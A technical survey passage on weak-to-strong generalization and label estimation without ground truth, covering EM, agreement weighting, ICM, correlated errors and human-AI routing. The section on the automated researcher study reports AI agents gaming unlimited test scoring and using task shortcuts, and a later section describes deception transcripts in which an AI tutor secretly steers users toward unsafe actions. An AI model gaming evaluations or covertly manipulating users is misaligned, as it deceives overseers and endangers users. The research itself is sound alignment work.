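In the study of automated researchers by Wen and colleagues, AI agents developed a version of EM that estimates separate error rates for each example. The task was to predict which of two chat responses people prefer. The method has four main steps:

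1. Prompt the untrained strong model to compare the responses, using several prompts and both response orders. Three prompts and two orders, for example, give six log-odds for each pair. Together these determine the prior.
2. Fit a model of the teacher's errors. Its inputs are the teacher's confidence, the average of the strong model's log-odds, how much they vary, and whether they agree with the weak label. The fit makes the observed weak labels as probable as possible and uses no ground truth.
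3. Combine the prior with the weak label to get a posterior, then adjust how sharp it is. Confident posteriors become sharper and uncertain ones softer.
4. Train the student on the posteriors, refit the error model using the student's predictions, and compute new posteriors. The method does this twice.

Suppose the strong model gives response A a probability of 0.35 and the teacher's weak label is A. If the error model estimates that the teacher picks A for 90% of such pairs when A is better and for 10% when B is better, the posterior for A is 0.83, so the weak label changes the preferred response from B to A. If the estimates are 55% and 45%, the weak label carries little information, so the posterior for A is only 0.40 and B is still preferred.

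Letting error rates vary with the input is more realistic than assuming they are the same everywhere. For example, the model could assign a teacher a higher error rate on long answers, as long as the inputs reveal the problem. But the extra flexibility also allows more incorrect explanations of the weak labels, with no ground truth to rule them out.

Using agreement as an input is questionable, because agreement depends on the weak label that the error model is supposed to explain. The later rounds also count some evidence twice, because the student learns from posteriors that include the weak labels, and the method then combines the student's predictions with the same labels. Stopping after two rounds limits this double counting. Despite these problems, the method reached a PGR of 0.78.

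### The automated researcher study

Wen and colleagues ran nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, as research agents. Each had its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague research direction. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared results and code. They worked for five days, or about 800 combined hours, at a cost of roughly $18,000.

The weak teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong model was Qwen3-4B-Base, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. The researchers prepared three tasks with two possible answers:

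| Task | Training and standard test data | Harder or different test data |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the better chat response | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Check a math solution | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
| Check a program | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

The agents developed their methods on the chat task. For comparison, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing approaches: training on all weak labels, training on only the confident ones, drawing out the strong model's knowledge without labels, and training the strong model to write critiques that help the teacher. The researchers' best PGR on the chat task was 0.23, while the agents reached 0.97.

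When all the agents started without separate directions, they soon settled on similar ideas, but according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, they still reached almost three times the human result. The technical report describes five of the agents' methods in detail:

| Method | Treatment of the weak labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement weighting with further refinement | Greatly reduces the weight of disagreements | 0.93 |
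| EM posterior | Combines them with the strong model's predictions | 0.78 |
| Overlap density | Keeps the half that best fits the strong model's representations | 0.75 |
| Two-stage curriculum | Trains on the more confident half, then on everything | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Replaces them with held-out predictions and softens those that are hard to learn | 0.62 |

The agreement method gets its second prediction from a probe, a small classifier that takes the strong model's hidden states as input. The probe is trained without labels to find a signal that reverses when the two responses are swapped. This signal can separate the responses without showing which one is better, so the method chooses the direction that agrees with most of the weak labels.

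If the probe and the teacher agree on an example, its weight is the higher of their two confidences. If they disagree, its weight is the lower confidence multiplied by a small constant. With confidences of 0.9 and 0.7 and a constant of 0.1, the weight is 0.9 if they agree and 0.07 if they disagree. The method therefore gives little weight to the examples where choosing the more confident source would affect the label.

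In the example of a thousand yes/no items, keeping only the labels on which the two models agree would leave 740 labels, 84% of them correct, compared with 70% of all the weak labels. This removes 180 of the teacher's 300 mistakes and only 80 correct labels, but it doesn't correct any errors.

After one pass through the weighted data, the agreement method makes small random changes to the student's parameters and moves them in the directions that make the student's predictions more confident and more consistent when the order of the responses is swapped. It then combines 16 separately trained students. The PGR of 0.93 is for the whole procedure, so it doesn't show how much the weighting contributes.

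Overlap density resembles the cut statistic. One of its four scores is the share of an example's nearest neighbors that have the same weak label. Another measures whether a simple classifier, trained on folds that exclude the example, can predict the weak label from the strong model's representation. The third is higher for examples with close neighbors. The fourth peaks when the weak label's confidence is about 89%, because very confident labels may reflect a shortcut and very uncertain ones may be noise. A filter based on confidence alone would rank a label at 99% above one at 89%.

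Of the five methods, EM uses probability in the most principled way, but the agreement method did better without estimating any error rates. Wen and colleagues note that modeling the probability that a label is correct may sound elegant yet do worse than simple self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own predictions.

### How far to trust the scores

The agents did not have the correct labels in their workspaces, but they could submit predictions for scoring any number of times. With unlimited scoring, a method can look better because it fits that particular test, because its author kept a lucky run, or because changes in the score reveal some of the correct answers. Wen and colleagues observed such behavior, as well as shortcuts that solved the math and code tasks without using the weak teacher. Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified these entries.

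Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed around ten over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents planned their submissions more carefully and the same problems appeared. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a follow-up on other problems, uses a separate evaluator that keeps the held-out data isolated. A monitor must also approve each agent's code before training. The agents still see their results on a leaderboard and use them to improve their methods.

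Even honest use of the scores gives the search an advantage that a developer would not have in practice. Computing PGR requires ground truth, so ground truth helped determine which methods were kept, even if none of them used it during training. A developer with only weak labels could not run this search on the target task and would have to take a finished method from another task and hope that it still works.

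The researchers tested this by applying two of the methods to math and code. They could retune the settings but not change the methods. The best method worked on both tasks, and its lower PGR, 0.47 on code, was still about twice the human result. The other method, which used the strong model's prompted predictions, reached a PGR of 0.75 on math but made the student worse on code.

Wen and colleagues also tried the EM method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's own data on which chat responses are more helpful. The best configuration improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary says this tested the agents' "most effective method," but the technical report says it tested the EM method, whose PGR was 0.78, compared with 0.97 for the most effective one. The headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*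 says the results "vanished in production," but this was a single trial of one method and is little evidence about the others.

The researchers think the strong model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Suppose the strong model gives response B a probability of only 0.52 of being better, while the weak model chooses A and is three times as likely to do so when A is better as when B is better. The posterior probability that A is better is then 0.73, almost the same as the 0.75 it would be without the strong model's prediction. If most examples are like this, the posterior labels are nearly the same as the weak labels, and training the student on them would help little.

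Wen and colleagues suspect they failed to bring out what the model knew. They asked it to answer immediately with "A" or "B" and did not try letting it reason first or scoring longer responses. Better prompting might produce a more useful prior, but they have not tested this.

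## Why confidence misleads where the two labels disagree

A strong model can be perfectly calibrated and still be wrong on most of the examples where its confidence would decide the label. Suppose it answers 500 yes/no questions, each with 90% confidence, and gets 450 right. The table splits the questions by whether the weak label gives the same answer.

| Weak label | Questions | Strong prediction right | Accuracy of strong prediction |
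|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 440 | 426 | 97% |
| Differs | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| Total | 500 | 450 | 90% |

The 90% figure is correct on average, but a selection rule can only change a label on the 60 disagreements. On those, the strong prediction is right 40% of the time and the weak label 60%. In a case like this, Lang and colleagues' selective method, which uses the strong model's answer whenever P(IK) is above 0.8, would replace 36 correct weak labels with wrong ones while correcting 24.

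Some of the drop is unavoidable. Strong predictions with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time overall, so if they are right more often than that when they agree with the weak label, they must be right less often when they disagree. The size of the drop depends on the teacher's accuracy. If the two sources make independent errors, a strong prediction with 90% confidence is right in 79% of its disagreements with a teacher that is 70% accurate, 69% with one that is 80% accurate, and 50% with one that is 90% accurate. In the example, the weak labels are right on 462 questions (426 + 36), or 92%, so independent errors alone would lower the figure to about 42%.

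The ideal rule allows for this by also using the teacher's confidence. If the teacher's confidence had been 92%, the rule would have chosen the weak label on all 60 disagreements, and at 80% it would have chosen the strong prediction on all of them.

A selection rule therefore needs calibration conditional on disagreement, meaning that confidence matches accuracy among the examples where the two labels differ. Ordinary recalibration doesn't provide this, because it replaces each stated confidence with the accuracy observed at that level across all examples, which here leaves 90% unchanged. Recalibrating on the disagreements alone would work, but it would require correct labels for some of them.

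### Confident errors

Many rules use the weak label only when the strong model is unsure, so they miss errors it makes with high confidence. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested how well the confidence of GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, separates its right answers from its wrong ones. They tried 19 confidence scores, such as the model's own estimate and the share of 20 attempts that gave the same answer, along with 20 recalibrated versions.

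On 191 questions from eight datasets, the best confidence score had an AUC of 0.81. On 306 transcripts from three deception datasets, where the task was to judge whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously, every score had an AUC of about 0.50, no better than guessing. The model was right on 77% of these transcripts, but its confidence did not indicate which ones. Recalibrating one of the scores cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 25.5 to 5.2 percentage points but left the AUC at 0.51, so the score was no more useful for selection.

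In the detailed results, the model was right on 14 of the 17 deception test transcripts where it was least confident (82%), compared with 73% of all deception test transcripts. Seventeen cases are too few to show that the model was more accurate when it was less confident, but sending these transcripts to a person would clearly not have targeted its errors.

The AUC of 0.81 may also overstate how well the model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. The 191 questions come from datasets of very different difficulty, and a score can get a high AUC by separating easy datasets from hard ones, even if it doesn't separate right from wrong answers within each dataset. That would fit the paper's observation that in some datasets the model was about equally confident in its right and wrong answers.

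### Errors that two models share

A selection rule can correct a confident error by the strong model only if the teacher is right. If the teacher makes the same error, the labels agree and the rule has no other label to choose. This happens in 14 of the 440 agreements in the opening example.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

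| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, a Stanford leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Some wrong options are more tempting than others to anyone who doesn't know the answer, so part of the excess over random choice may come from the questions rather than from anything the models have in common. The cause matters little for selection, which cannot detect a shared error either way.

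Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after controlling for these factors. On HELM, their regression predicts that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation above average in accuracy, will choose the same wrong option 74% of the time. If one of them is instead one standard deviation below average, which is closer to a weak teacher and a strong student, the prediction falls to 58%, so most of the overlap remains.

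Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. The paper takes this as a sign that the group "knows" the answer, but that may be too generous, because 15 independent random guesses among four options would include the correct one 98.7% of the time.

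On yes/no questions, Kim and colleagues' measure is no help, because two wrong answers are always the same. Goel and colleagues designed one that works there too, called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two models with these accuracies would agree if their errors were independent. A CAPA of 0 means they agree no more often than that, and 1 is the maximum. In the example of a thousand yes/no items, the sources agree on 74%. The expected agreement is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%, so CAPA is (0.74 − 0.62)/(1 − 0.62), or about 0.32.

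That calculation uses hard labels. The full measure uses probabilities, so if one model gives "yes" 0.49 and the other gives it 0.51, they count as nearly identical rather than as opposites. Calculating the observed agreement doesn't require ground truth, but calculating the expected agreement does, because it depends on each model's accuracy. Two independent sources that were each 85% accurate would also agree on about 74% of the items, so agreement alone can't distinguish them from the pair in the example.

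Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the trend.

Models also grade similar models leniently. When Qwen2.5-72B graded free-text answers without being given the correct solutions, it marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% versus 41%). A strong model that checks weak labels from its own model family could likewise accept too many wrong ones.

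### How similarity affects the student

Goel and colleagues also measured the similarity between teacher and student before weak-to-strong training. Students gained less on tasks where the two were more similar, with a correlation of −0.85. Most of this correlation reflects the difference in accuracy between the two models. Controlling for that difference weakened it to −0.35, which is still statistically significant.

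The trained students were right on 71.9% of the test items that a strong model trained on ground truth got right and the teacher got wrong. They were right on 42.2% of the items that only the teacher got right.

Because the tasks have two answers, these figures show which source the students followed. The students gave the strong model's answer on 71.9% of the disagreements where it was correct and on 57.8% of those where it was wrong. Training on weak labels with the auxiliary confidence loss therefore selected between the two sources fairly poorly, since the students followed the strong model only 14 percentage points more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

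### Labels from the strong model alone

One way to keep the teacher's errors out of the strong predictions is to get labels from the strong model without any teacher. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, do this with Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which looks for a set of labels that fit together well. It gives each possible set a score:

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

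To compute mutual predictability, the method gives the pretrained model all the labels except one, records the log-probability the model assigns to the missing label, and sums these over all examples. The score is high if the labels seem to follow a single concept that the model has learned. A contradiction is a pair of labels that can't both be right, such as two different answers to the same math problem that are both labeled correct. Without the contradiction term, the method could get a high score by labeling everything "true." The constant α balances the two terms.

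There are too many possible sets to check them all, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and ask the model for its most likely label, given the current ones. Examples that already have a label can come up again, which allows the method to correct earlier mistakes.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, try the consistent combinations and choose the one with the highest score.
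4. Keep the change if it raises the total score. If it lowers the score, keep it only with some probability, which gets smaller for larger drops and as the search goes on.

The results were good enough that the researchers suspected the correct labels had leaked. They repeated the experiment with the labels deleted from the file, and one of them replicated it independently with different code. Llama 3 models trained on ICM labels matched models trained on ground truth at checking grade-school math solutions and recognizing common misconceptions. They beat models trained on labels from individual crowdworkers at judging preferences between chat responses.

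ICM also worked for identifying which of two blog posts a man wrote, a task the model does much better than people. It reached about 80% accuracy, the same as with ground-truth labels, while five human annotators averaged 60%. In the largest test, Wen and colleagues used ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on math and coding.

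A high score shows only that the labels are coherent. To demonstrate this, the researchers built a task in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no reason to connect poem quality with the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing.

### When another feature is more prominent than truth

The poem task is artificial, and failing at it does little harm. Failure is worse on a dataset where some other feature is just as coherent as truth and more prominent to the model. Suppose a strong model labels a math solution "correct" whenever a person in the prompt agrees with it. If the person agrees with a wrong solution, the model will confidently label it "correct", and that label will be consistent with its other labels. A weak teacher that ignores the person may label the solution "incorrect", and a rule that takes the more confident label would then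 discard the right one.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens. It compared several ways to get labels from a model without ground truth for the task, some using prompts and others using probes of the model's internal activity. In place of ICM, it used a method that needs less compute and repeatedly prompts the model with its own earlier labels. Previous work had found this method about as accurate as ICM.

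One task was to pick the correct one of two solutions to a math problem. The researchers changed one of the two at random, so the change carried no information about which was correct. When they added a character who agreed with one solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than 5 points when the change was extra punctuation, and less than 2 when it was a different verb tense. The researchers think the character's opinion had the largest effect because it was the most prominent of the three features to the model.

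A second task used political statements, each with one label for factual accuracy and another for political leaning. Every method gave answers closer to the leaning labels than to the accuracy labels when the prompt asked about leaning, as it should, but nearly every method also did so when the prompt asked about accuracy.

**Class imbalance.** Developers often need to find rare problems, so nearly all of their unlabeled examples may belong to one class. In one test, the task was to rank malicious computer commands as less safe than harmless ones. When 99% or 100% of the training data was safe, only one method had an AUC above 0.75. It was a probe trained on number comparisons with known answers instead of the unbalanced data. Its AUC was 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

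An imbalance between right and wrong training solutions didn't always hurt performance. On math, two kinds of unsupervised probe did at least as well when every training solution was wrong as when half were right, which surprised the researchers. The same probes did much worse when every solution was right.

**Unanswerable questions.** The last test mixed math solutions with political value judgments, such as claims about what a government ought to do, which have no correct label. A good method would give extreme scores to the math solutions and middling ones to the value judgments. Canavan and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the math solutions, where 50% would mean that the scores were equally spread out on both kinds of item. Every method without ground truth for the task was below 60%, including some that separated right from wrong solutions well. A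 confidence threshold would therefore accept many labels for questions that have no answer.

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies:

- **Adding easy labeled examples.** They trained a probe on the unlabeled data and on simple number comparisons with known answers at the same time. The hope was that the easy examples would steer the probe away from irrelevant features.
- **Combining many probes.** They added up the scores of 128 or 256 probes, in case at least some of them had found the right concept. One version reversed any probe that disagreed with the others on most examples. Another gave more weight to probes that did well on the easy labeled examples.

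Neither remedy worked reliably across the tests, but both sometimes helped. On the political statements, for instance, the only methods whose answers were closer to factual accuracy than to political leaning were combinations of probes. A vote among probes can probably correct for a feature that misleads a few of them, but if it misleads most of them, the vote will make the error look more certain.

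The researchers didn't test fine-tuning or any weak-to-strong method, so the results are only indirect evidence about a student trained on weak labels. Some of the datasets are also unrealistic, particularly the mix of math and politics. Still, the tests show how the standard datasets can make a method look safer than it is. They also raise the problem of silent failure, since a developer without ground truth would see confident, consistent labels whether the method worked or failed.

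### Two studies that route between people and AI

Two studies with human raters show how much these problems matter in practice. In both, people are the weak teacher and a more accurate AI is the strong model. The researchers used the AI's answer when the AI was confident and the human raters' answer when it was not.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied fact-checking at Google DeepMind. The task was to decide whether a sentence in a response from Gemini, Google's AI model, was accurate. An AI rater broke each sentence into claims, searched the web for evidence and gave a rating. It did this 50 times per sentence. Its answer was the most common rating, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that gave that rating. A group of 475 people rated the same sentences without the AI rater's help, giving each sentence an average of 5.5 ratings. When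 the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the researchers used the majority vote of the human ratings instead.

In a study directed by Jain, Xu and colleagues tried the same idea on a much wider range of tasks. They collected 1,886 items from nine sources, including science questions, long reading passages, logic puzzles and the deception transcripts. GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times, and 420 people provided at least three answers per item. The researchers dropped one dataset on which the AI was almost always right. They used 40% of the remaining items to recalibrate the confidences and choose thresholds, and the other 60% to test the results.

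| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Items scored | 1,918 | 952 |
| People alone (majority vote) | 80.6% | 49.9% |
| AI alone | 87.7% | 68.9% |
| Best combination, with unaided people | 89.3% | 69.3% |
| Items with low AI confidence | 280 | 122 |
| People on those items | 71.3% | 35.2% |
| AI on those items | 60.5% | 37.7% |

In the fact-checking study, the combination was more accurate than either source alone. People were 10.8 points more accurate than the AI on the 280 sentences they took over. This gave a net gain of about 30 correct labels, or 1.6 points on the whole dataset. The gain is statistically significant, but the estimate may be slightly too high because the researchers chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy. Still, other thresholds below 0.74 also improved accuracy.

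In the broader study, the gain of 0.4 points amounts to about four items out of 952. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect this small, so the result is compatible with no gain. Yet people were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9% of the items, so a selector that always picked the correct label when either one was correct would have reached about 78% accuracy.

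### Why only one combination worked

The studies differ mainly in how well people did on the items where the AI was unsure. In the fact-checking study, the AI's accuracy fell from about 92% on the sentences it kept to 60.5% on those it handed over, while people's accuracy fell much less. Jain and colleagues attribute their result to this difference in how far accuracy fell and to a fairly well-calibrated confidence score. In the broader study, the items that were hard for the AI were usually hard for people too.

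As in the example of a thousand items, switching to the human label improves accuracy only if people are right on more than half of the items that only one side got right. Across Xu and colleagues' whole dataset, the people's share of these items was about 24%. On the 122 low-confidence items, perfect routing would have reached 53.3%, which implies that only the people were right on 19 items and only the AI on 22. The people's share there was therefore about 46%, so low confidence was a useful signal but not strong enough for switching to help on average. In the fact-checking study, the people's share must have been above half, since they came out ahead by about 30 sentences.

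The human raters were also 19 points less accurate than the AI in the broader study, compared with 7 points in fact-checking. They were laypeople, which is a serious handicap on graduate-level science questions, and experts might have added more.

The type of task probably matters too. One dataset in the broader study, FACTS Search, resembles the fact-checking task because its questions call for a web search. On its 20 low-confidence test questions, people got nine right and the AI six, which accounts for three of the four items gained. The sample is tiny, but the result is consistent with the earlier study.

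### Showing people the AI's answer

Letting the AI help people with difficult items can make them more accurate, but the two labels may stop being independent. Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. On the low-confidence items, this raised the average accuracy of individual raters from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 points where the AI's own answer was right, but only 5.3 points, and not statistically significant, where it was wrong. People adopted an AI suggestion 77% of the time when the AI was right and 61% when it was wrong. Much of the apparent improvement in the human labels therefore came from copying the AI, which adds nothing to a combination that already includes the AI's answer.

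Jain and colleagues had more success with assistance that showed the search results and selected quotations, but not the AI's reasoning or verdict. Of the nine forms of assistance they tried, only this one significantly improved accuracy on the 280 sentences. Where the AI was right, the evidence raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. Where the AI was wrong, they scored 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, so the evidence did not make them more likely to repeat the AI's errors. Using these ratings brought the combined accuracy to 91.3%.

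When the researchers repeated the experiment with the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice, showing the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. Combining the AI with unaided people still worked and reached 90.3% accuracy.

### Where people could have helped most

Deception detection was one of the tasks where combining people and AI could help most, but confidence was useless there. In the Hidden Agenda transcripts, an AI tutor secretly tries to get a user to do something unsafe, such as clicking on a suspicious link. People were right on 83.3% of the test transcripts and the AI on 81.7%, but they made different mistakes. The transcripts that only people got right involved social manipulation, such as steering a conversation to obtain a researcher's email address, while those that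 only the AI got right involved technical threats, such as harmful links disguised as teaching material.

A rule based on the type of threat might therefore do better here than one based on confidence. FACTS Search showed a similar split. All 12 questions that only people got right could be answered with a single lookup, while the AI was better at questions that required several connected facts. However, Xu and colleagues found these patterns by reading examples whose correct answers they already knew, and they haven't tested such a rule on new ones.

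## What can be learned about accuracy without ground truth

Xu and colleagues needed the correct answers to see where people did better than the AI. A developer without ground truth has only the two sets of labels and can count how often they match. The match rate puts only loose bounds on how accurate the two sources can be.

### What the disagreement rate implies

Suppose two sources answer the same yes/no questions and disagree on a share D of them. Exactly one source is right in each disagreement. Where they agree, both are right or both are wrong. Two limits follow without any further assumptions:

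- **The difference in accuracy is at most D.** It reaches D only if the same source is right in every disagreement.
- **The average of the two accuracies is between D/2 and 1 − D/2.** It is lowest if both sources are wrong wherever they agree, and highest if both are right.

In the example of a thousand yes/no items, the sources disagree on 26%, so their average accuracy could be anywhere from 13% to 87%. The actual average is 75%. Knowing one source's accuracy would not determine the other's. If the developer knew that the strong model was right on 80% of the items, the weak teacher could still be right on anywhere from 54% to 94% of them.

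With three or more classes, both sources can be wrong when they disagree, so the lower limit on their average accuracy drops to zero. The upper limit stays the same.

### Adding independence

The limits get narrower if the sources make independent errors and each is equally accurate on true "yes" and true "no" items. With accuracies p and q, this gives the expected agreement used in CAPA:

agreement rate = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

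Many pairs of accuracies give the same agreement rate. These four all give 62%:

| Weak teacher | Strong model |
|---|---|
| 70% | 80% |
| 80% | 70% |
| 100% | 62% |
| 30% | 20% |

As the first two pairs show, we can't tell from the agreement rate which source is better, because swapping p and q leaves the formula unchanged. The last pair is the first with every answer reversed, which also leaves the agreement rate unchanged. If we assume that both sources are better than chance, we can rule out that pair, and each accuracy must be between 62% and 100%.

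That lower limit depends on the independence assumption. In the example of a thousand items, the sources agree on 74%, so the limit would put both at 74% accuracy or higher, but the weak teacher is right on only 70%. Putting the strong model's true accuracy of 80% into the formula produces an even larger error. It gives the teacher an accuracy of 90%, the same wrong answer that expectation-maximization reached from these numbers.

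### What a third source adds

A third independent source makes it possible to solve for all three accuracies. The algebra is simpler with a rescaled accuracy, a = 2p − 1, which is 0 for a source that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Let E12 be the agreement rate of sources 1 and 2 minus their disagreement rate. Under the same assumptions as before,

E12 = a1 × a2, E13 = a1 × a3, E23 = a2 × a3

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third removes a2 and a3, which leaves

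a1 = √(E12 × E13 / E23)

Suppose source 1 is the weak teacher, source 2 is the strong model, and source 3 is another model. The teacher agrees with the strong model on 62% of items and with source 3 on 60%, and the strong model agrees with source 3 on 65%. The three values of E are 0.24, 0.20 and 0.30. Then a1 = √(0.24 × 0.20 / 0.30) = 0.4, so the teacher's accuracy is 70%. The same steps give 80% for the strong model and 75% for source 3.

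These estimates are subject to sampling error. With 1,000 items, the 95% margin of error on the teacher's 70% estimate would be about 4.5 points either way. More unlabeled data reduces this uncertainty but not the error from a false assumption.

Suppose the strong model and the third source share some errors and therefore agree on 75% of items instead of 65%. E23 rises from 0.30 to 0.50, and nothing else changes.

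| Source | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate when sources 2 and 3 share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Weak teacher | 70% | 70% | 65.5% |
| 2. Strong model | 80% | 80% | 88.7% |
| 3. Third source | 75% | 75% | 82.3% |

Like expectation-maximization, the formula counts the extra agreement as accuracy, so it overrates the two sources that share errors and underrates the independent one.

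Shared errors can even reverse the estimated ranking of the models. A developer who needs a third source might use a second small model as another teacher. Suppose the strong model is right on 80% of items and each teacher on 70%. If all three made independent errors, the teachers would agree with each other on 58% of items. If the teachers come from the same model family and agree on 68% instead, the formula estimates the strong model's accuracy at 70% and each teacher's at 80%. A vote weighted by these estimates would follow the teachers whenever they agreed. It would be right on 79.6% of items, slightly below the strong model's 80%.

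### Methods for more sources and other kinds of error

*Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) traces this idea to a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene, who treated the true label as a hidden variable that explains why independent sources agree. The idea is usually applied with expectation-maximization. According to *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013), this method can stop at a solution that is only locally optimal, so the starting guess matters.

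Parisi and colleagues avoid this problem by using covariances, which measure how strongly two sources' answers vary together. They also drop the assumption that a source is equally accurate on both classes. With answers written as +1 and −1, they prove that

covariance of two sources = a1 × a2 × (1 − b²)

Here a is calculated from balanced accuracy, the average of a source's accuracy on true "yes" items and on true "no" items, and b is the difference between the shares of the two classes. The factor 1 − b² is the same for every pair of sources, so it affects the sources' estimated accuracies but not their ranking. If 90% of items belong to one class and the developer assumes an even split, a source with a balanced accuracy of 70% will appear to have a balanced accuracy of 62%.

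Steinhardt and Liang show that three independent sources are enough to recover each source's full confusion matrix and the share of each class. Counting the unknowns on a yes/no task shows why three are needed. Three sources can give eight patterns of answers, whose frequencies provide seven independent numbers. This matches the seven unknowns, which are two error rates for each source and the share of "yes" items. With two sources, there are five unknowns but only three numbers. Steinhardt and Liang note that two sources can't identify the unknowns exactly, though they can probably give upper limits on the error.

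The result holds regardless of how the model was trained or how much the new data differs from its training data. It also covers sources that are independent only within subtypes of a class, such as different ways of writing the digit 4. But the number of examples needed grows quickly with the number of classes, and it also grows when a class is rare or the sources are close to guessing. No amount of data is enough if the sources' answers are unrelated to the truth.

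Even in the best case, unlabeled data can't show which class is which. Steinhardt and Liang give the example of a model that has learned to recognize the digits 0 and 1. If someone then swaps the meanings of the two digits, the model is always wrong, but the unlabeled data looks the same. Their method therefore returns the lowest error rate under any naming of the classes, which is correct only if the model's predictions roughly match the true labels. Parisi and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by assuming that most sources are better than chance.

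### Detecting shared errors

Three agreement rates can't show that the independence assumption is false, because the formula usually finds three plausible accuracies that fit them exactly. Four sources allow a partial check. They provide six agreement rates but have only four unknown accuracies, and under independence

E12 × E34 = E13 × E24 = E14 × E23

If the third product is larger than the other two, some of the sources probably share errors. The check doesn't show whether those are sources 1 and 4 or sources 2 and 3.

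Parisi and colleagues analyze a larger version of this problem, in which a "cartel" of sources tracks a target other than the truth. The covariances between the other sources depend on how accurate those sources are, while the covariances within the cartel depend on how closely its members match their shared target. A single set of accuracies can't explain the combined pattern, so a developer with enough sources can detect the cartel. Their weighted vote is robust to a small enough cartel.

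If every source shares the same bias, their agreements again fit a single hidden label, and all the checks pass. Suppose four weak teachers are meant to judge whether an answer is correct but actually respond to its length, and each makes independent mistakes about length. The method would then estimate how accurately each teacher detects long answers. It finds whatever hidden label makes the sources independent of one another given that label, and we have to assume that this label is the correct one.

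*Ranking and Combining Latent Structured Predictive Scores without Labeled Data* (Afshar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) models the dependence between sources. This is more realistic than assuming independence, but it still requires an assumption about the form of that dependence.

### How far the student departs from its labels

Another observable quantity is how much a trained student's predictions differ from the weak labels it was trained on. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call this the misfit. They prove that under certain conditions

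student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

A model's error is the average squared difference between its output and the correct value, and the misfit is the average squared difference between the student's output and the weak label. If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15. A developer without ground truth would know only the misfit, and so would know that the student's error is at least 0.05 lower than the teacher's, but not how large either error is.

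The conditions are much the same as for the guarantee on reverse KL. The student must be able to learn the correct function and the average of any two functions it can learn, and training must find the learnable function closest to the weak labels.

The proof is geometric. The functions the student could learn form a convex set, and training picks the point in it nearest to the teacher. From that point, the directions to the truth and to the teacher are at least 90 degrees apart. By the Pythagorean theorem, the squared distance from teacher to truth is at least the squared distance from student to truth plus the squared distance from student to teacher.

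Counting a departure from the teacher as an improvement assumes that the student can learn the correct function. If the teacher is perfect and the student cannot learn the task, the misfit is large, but every departure from the teacher is a mistake. Charikar and colleagues also prove a version without this assumption, which adds a term that grows with the lowest error the student could reach. Measuring that error would require ground truth.

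In their experiments on synthetic data and three datasets of molecular properties, the improvement closely matched the misfit. These tasks involve predicting a number, and for such tasks a student that retrains only a final linear layer meets the condition about averages. Hard yes/no answers violate it, because the average of a "yes" and a "no" is neither. If the inequality held for them, the student would have to be right every time it disagreed with its teacher, since its accuracy can't exceed the teacher's by more than the rate at which the two disagree.

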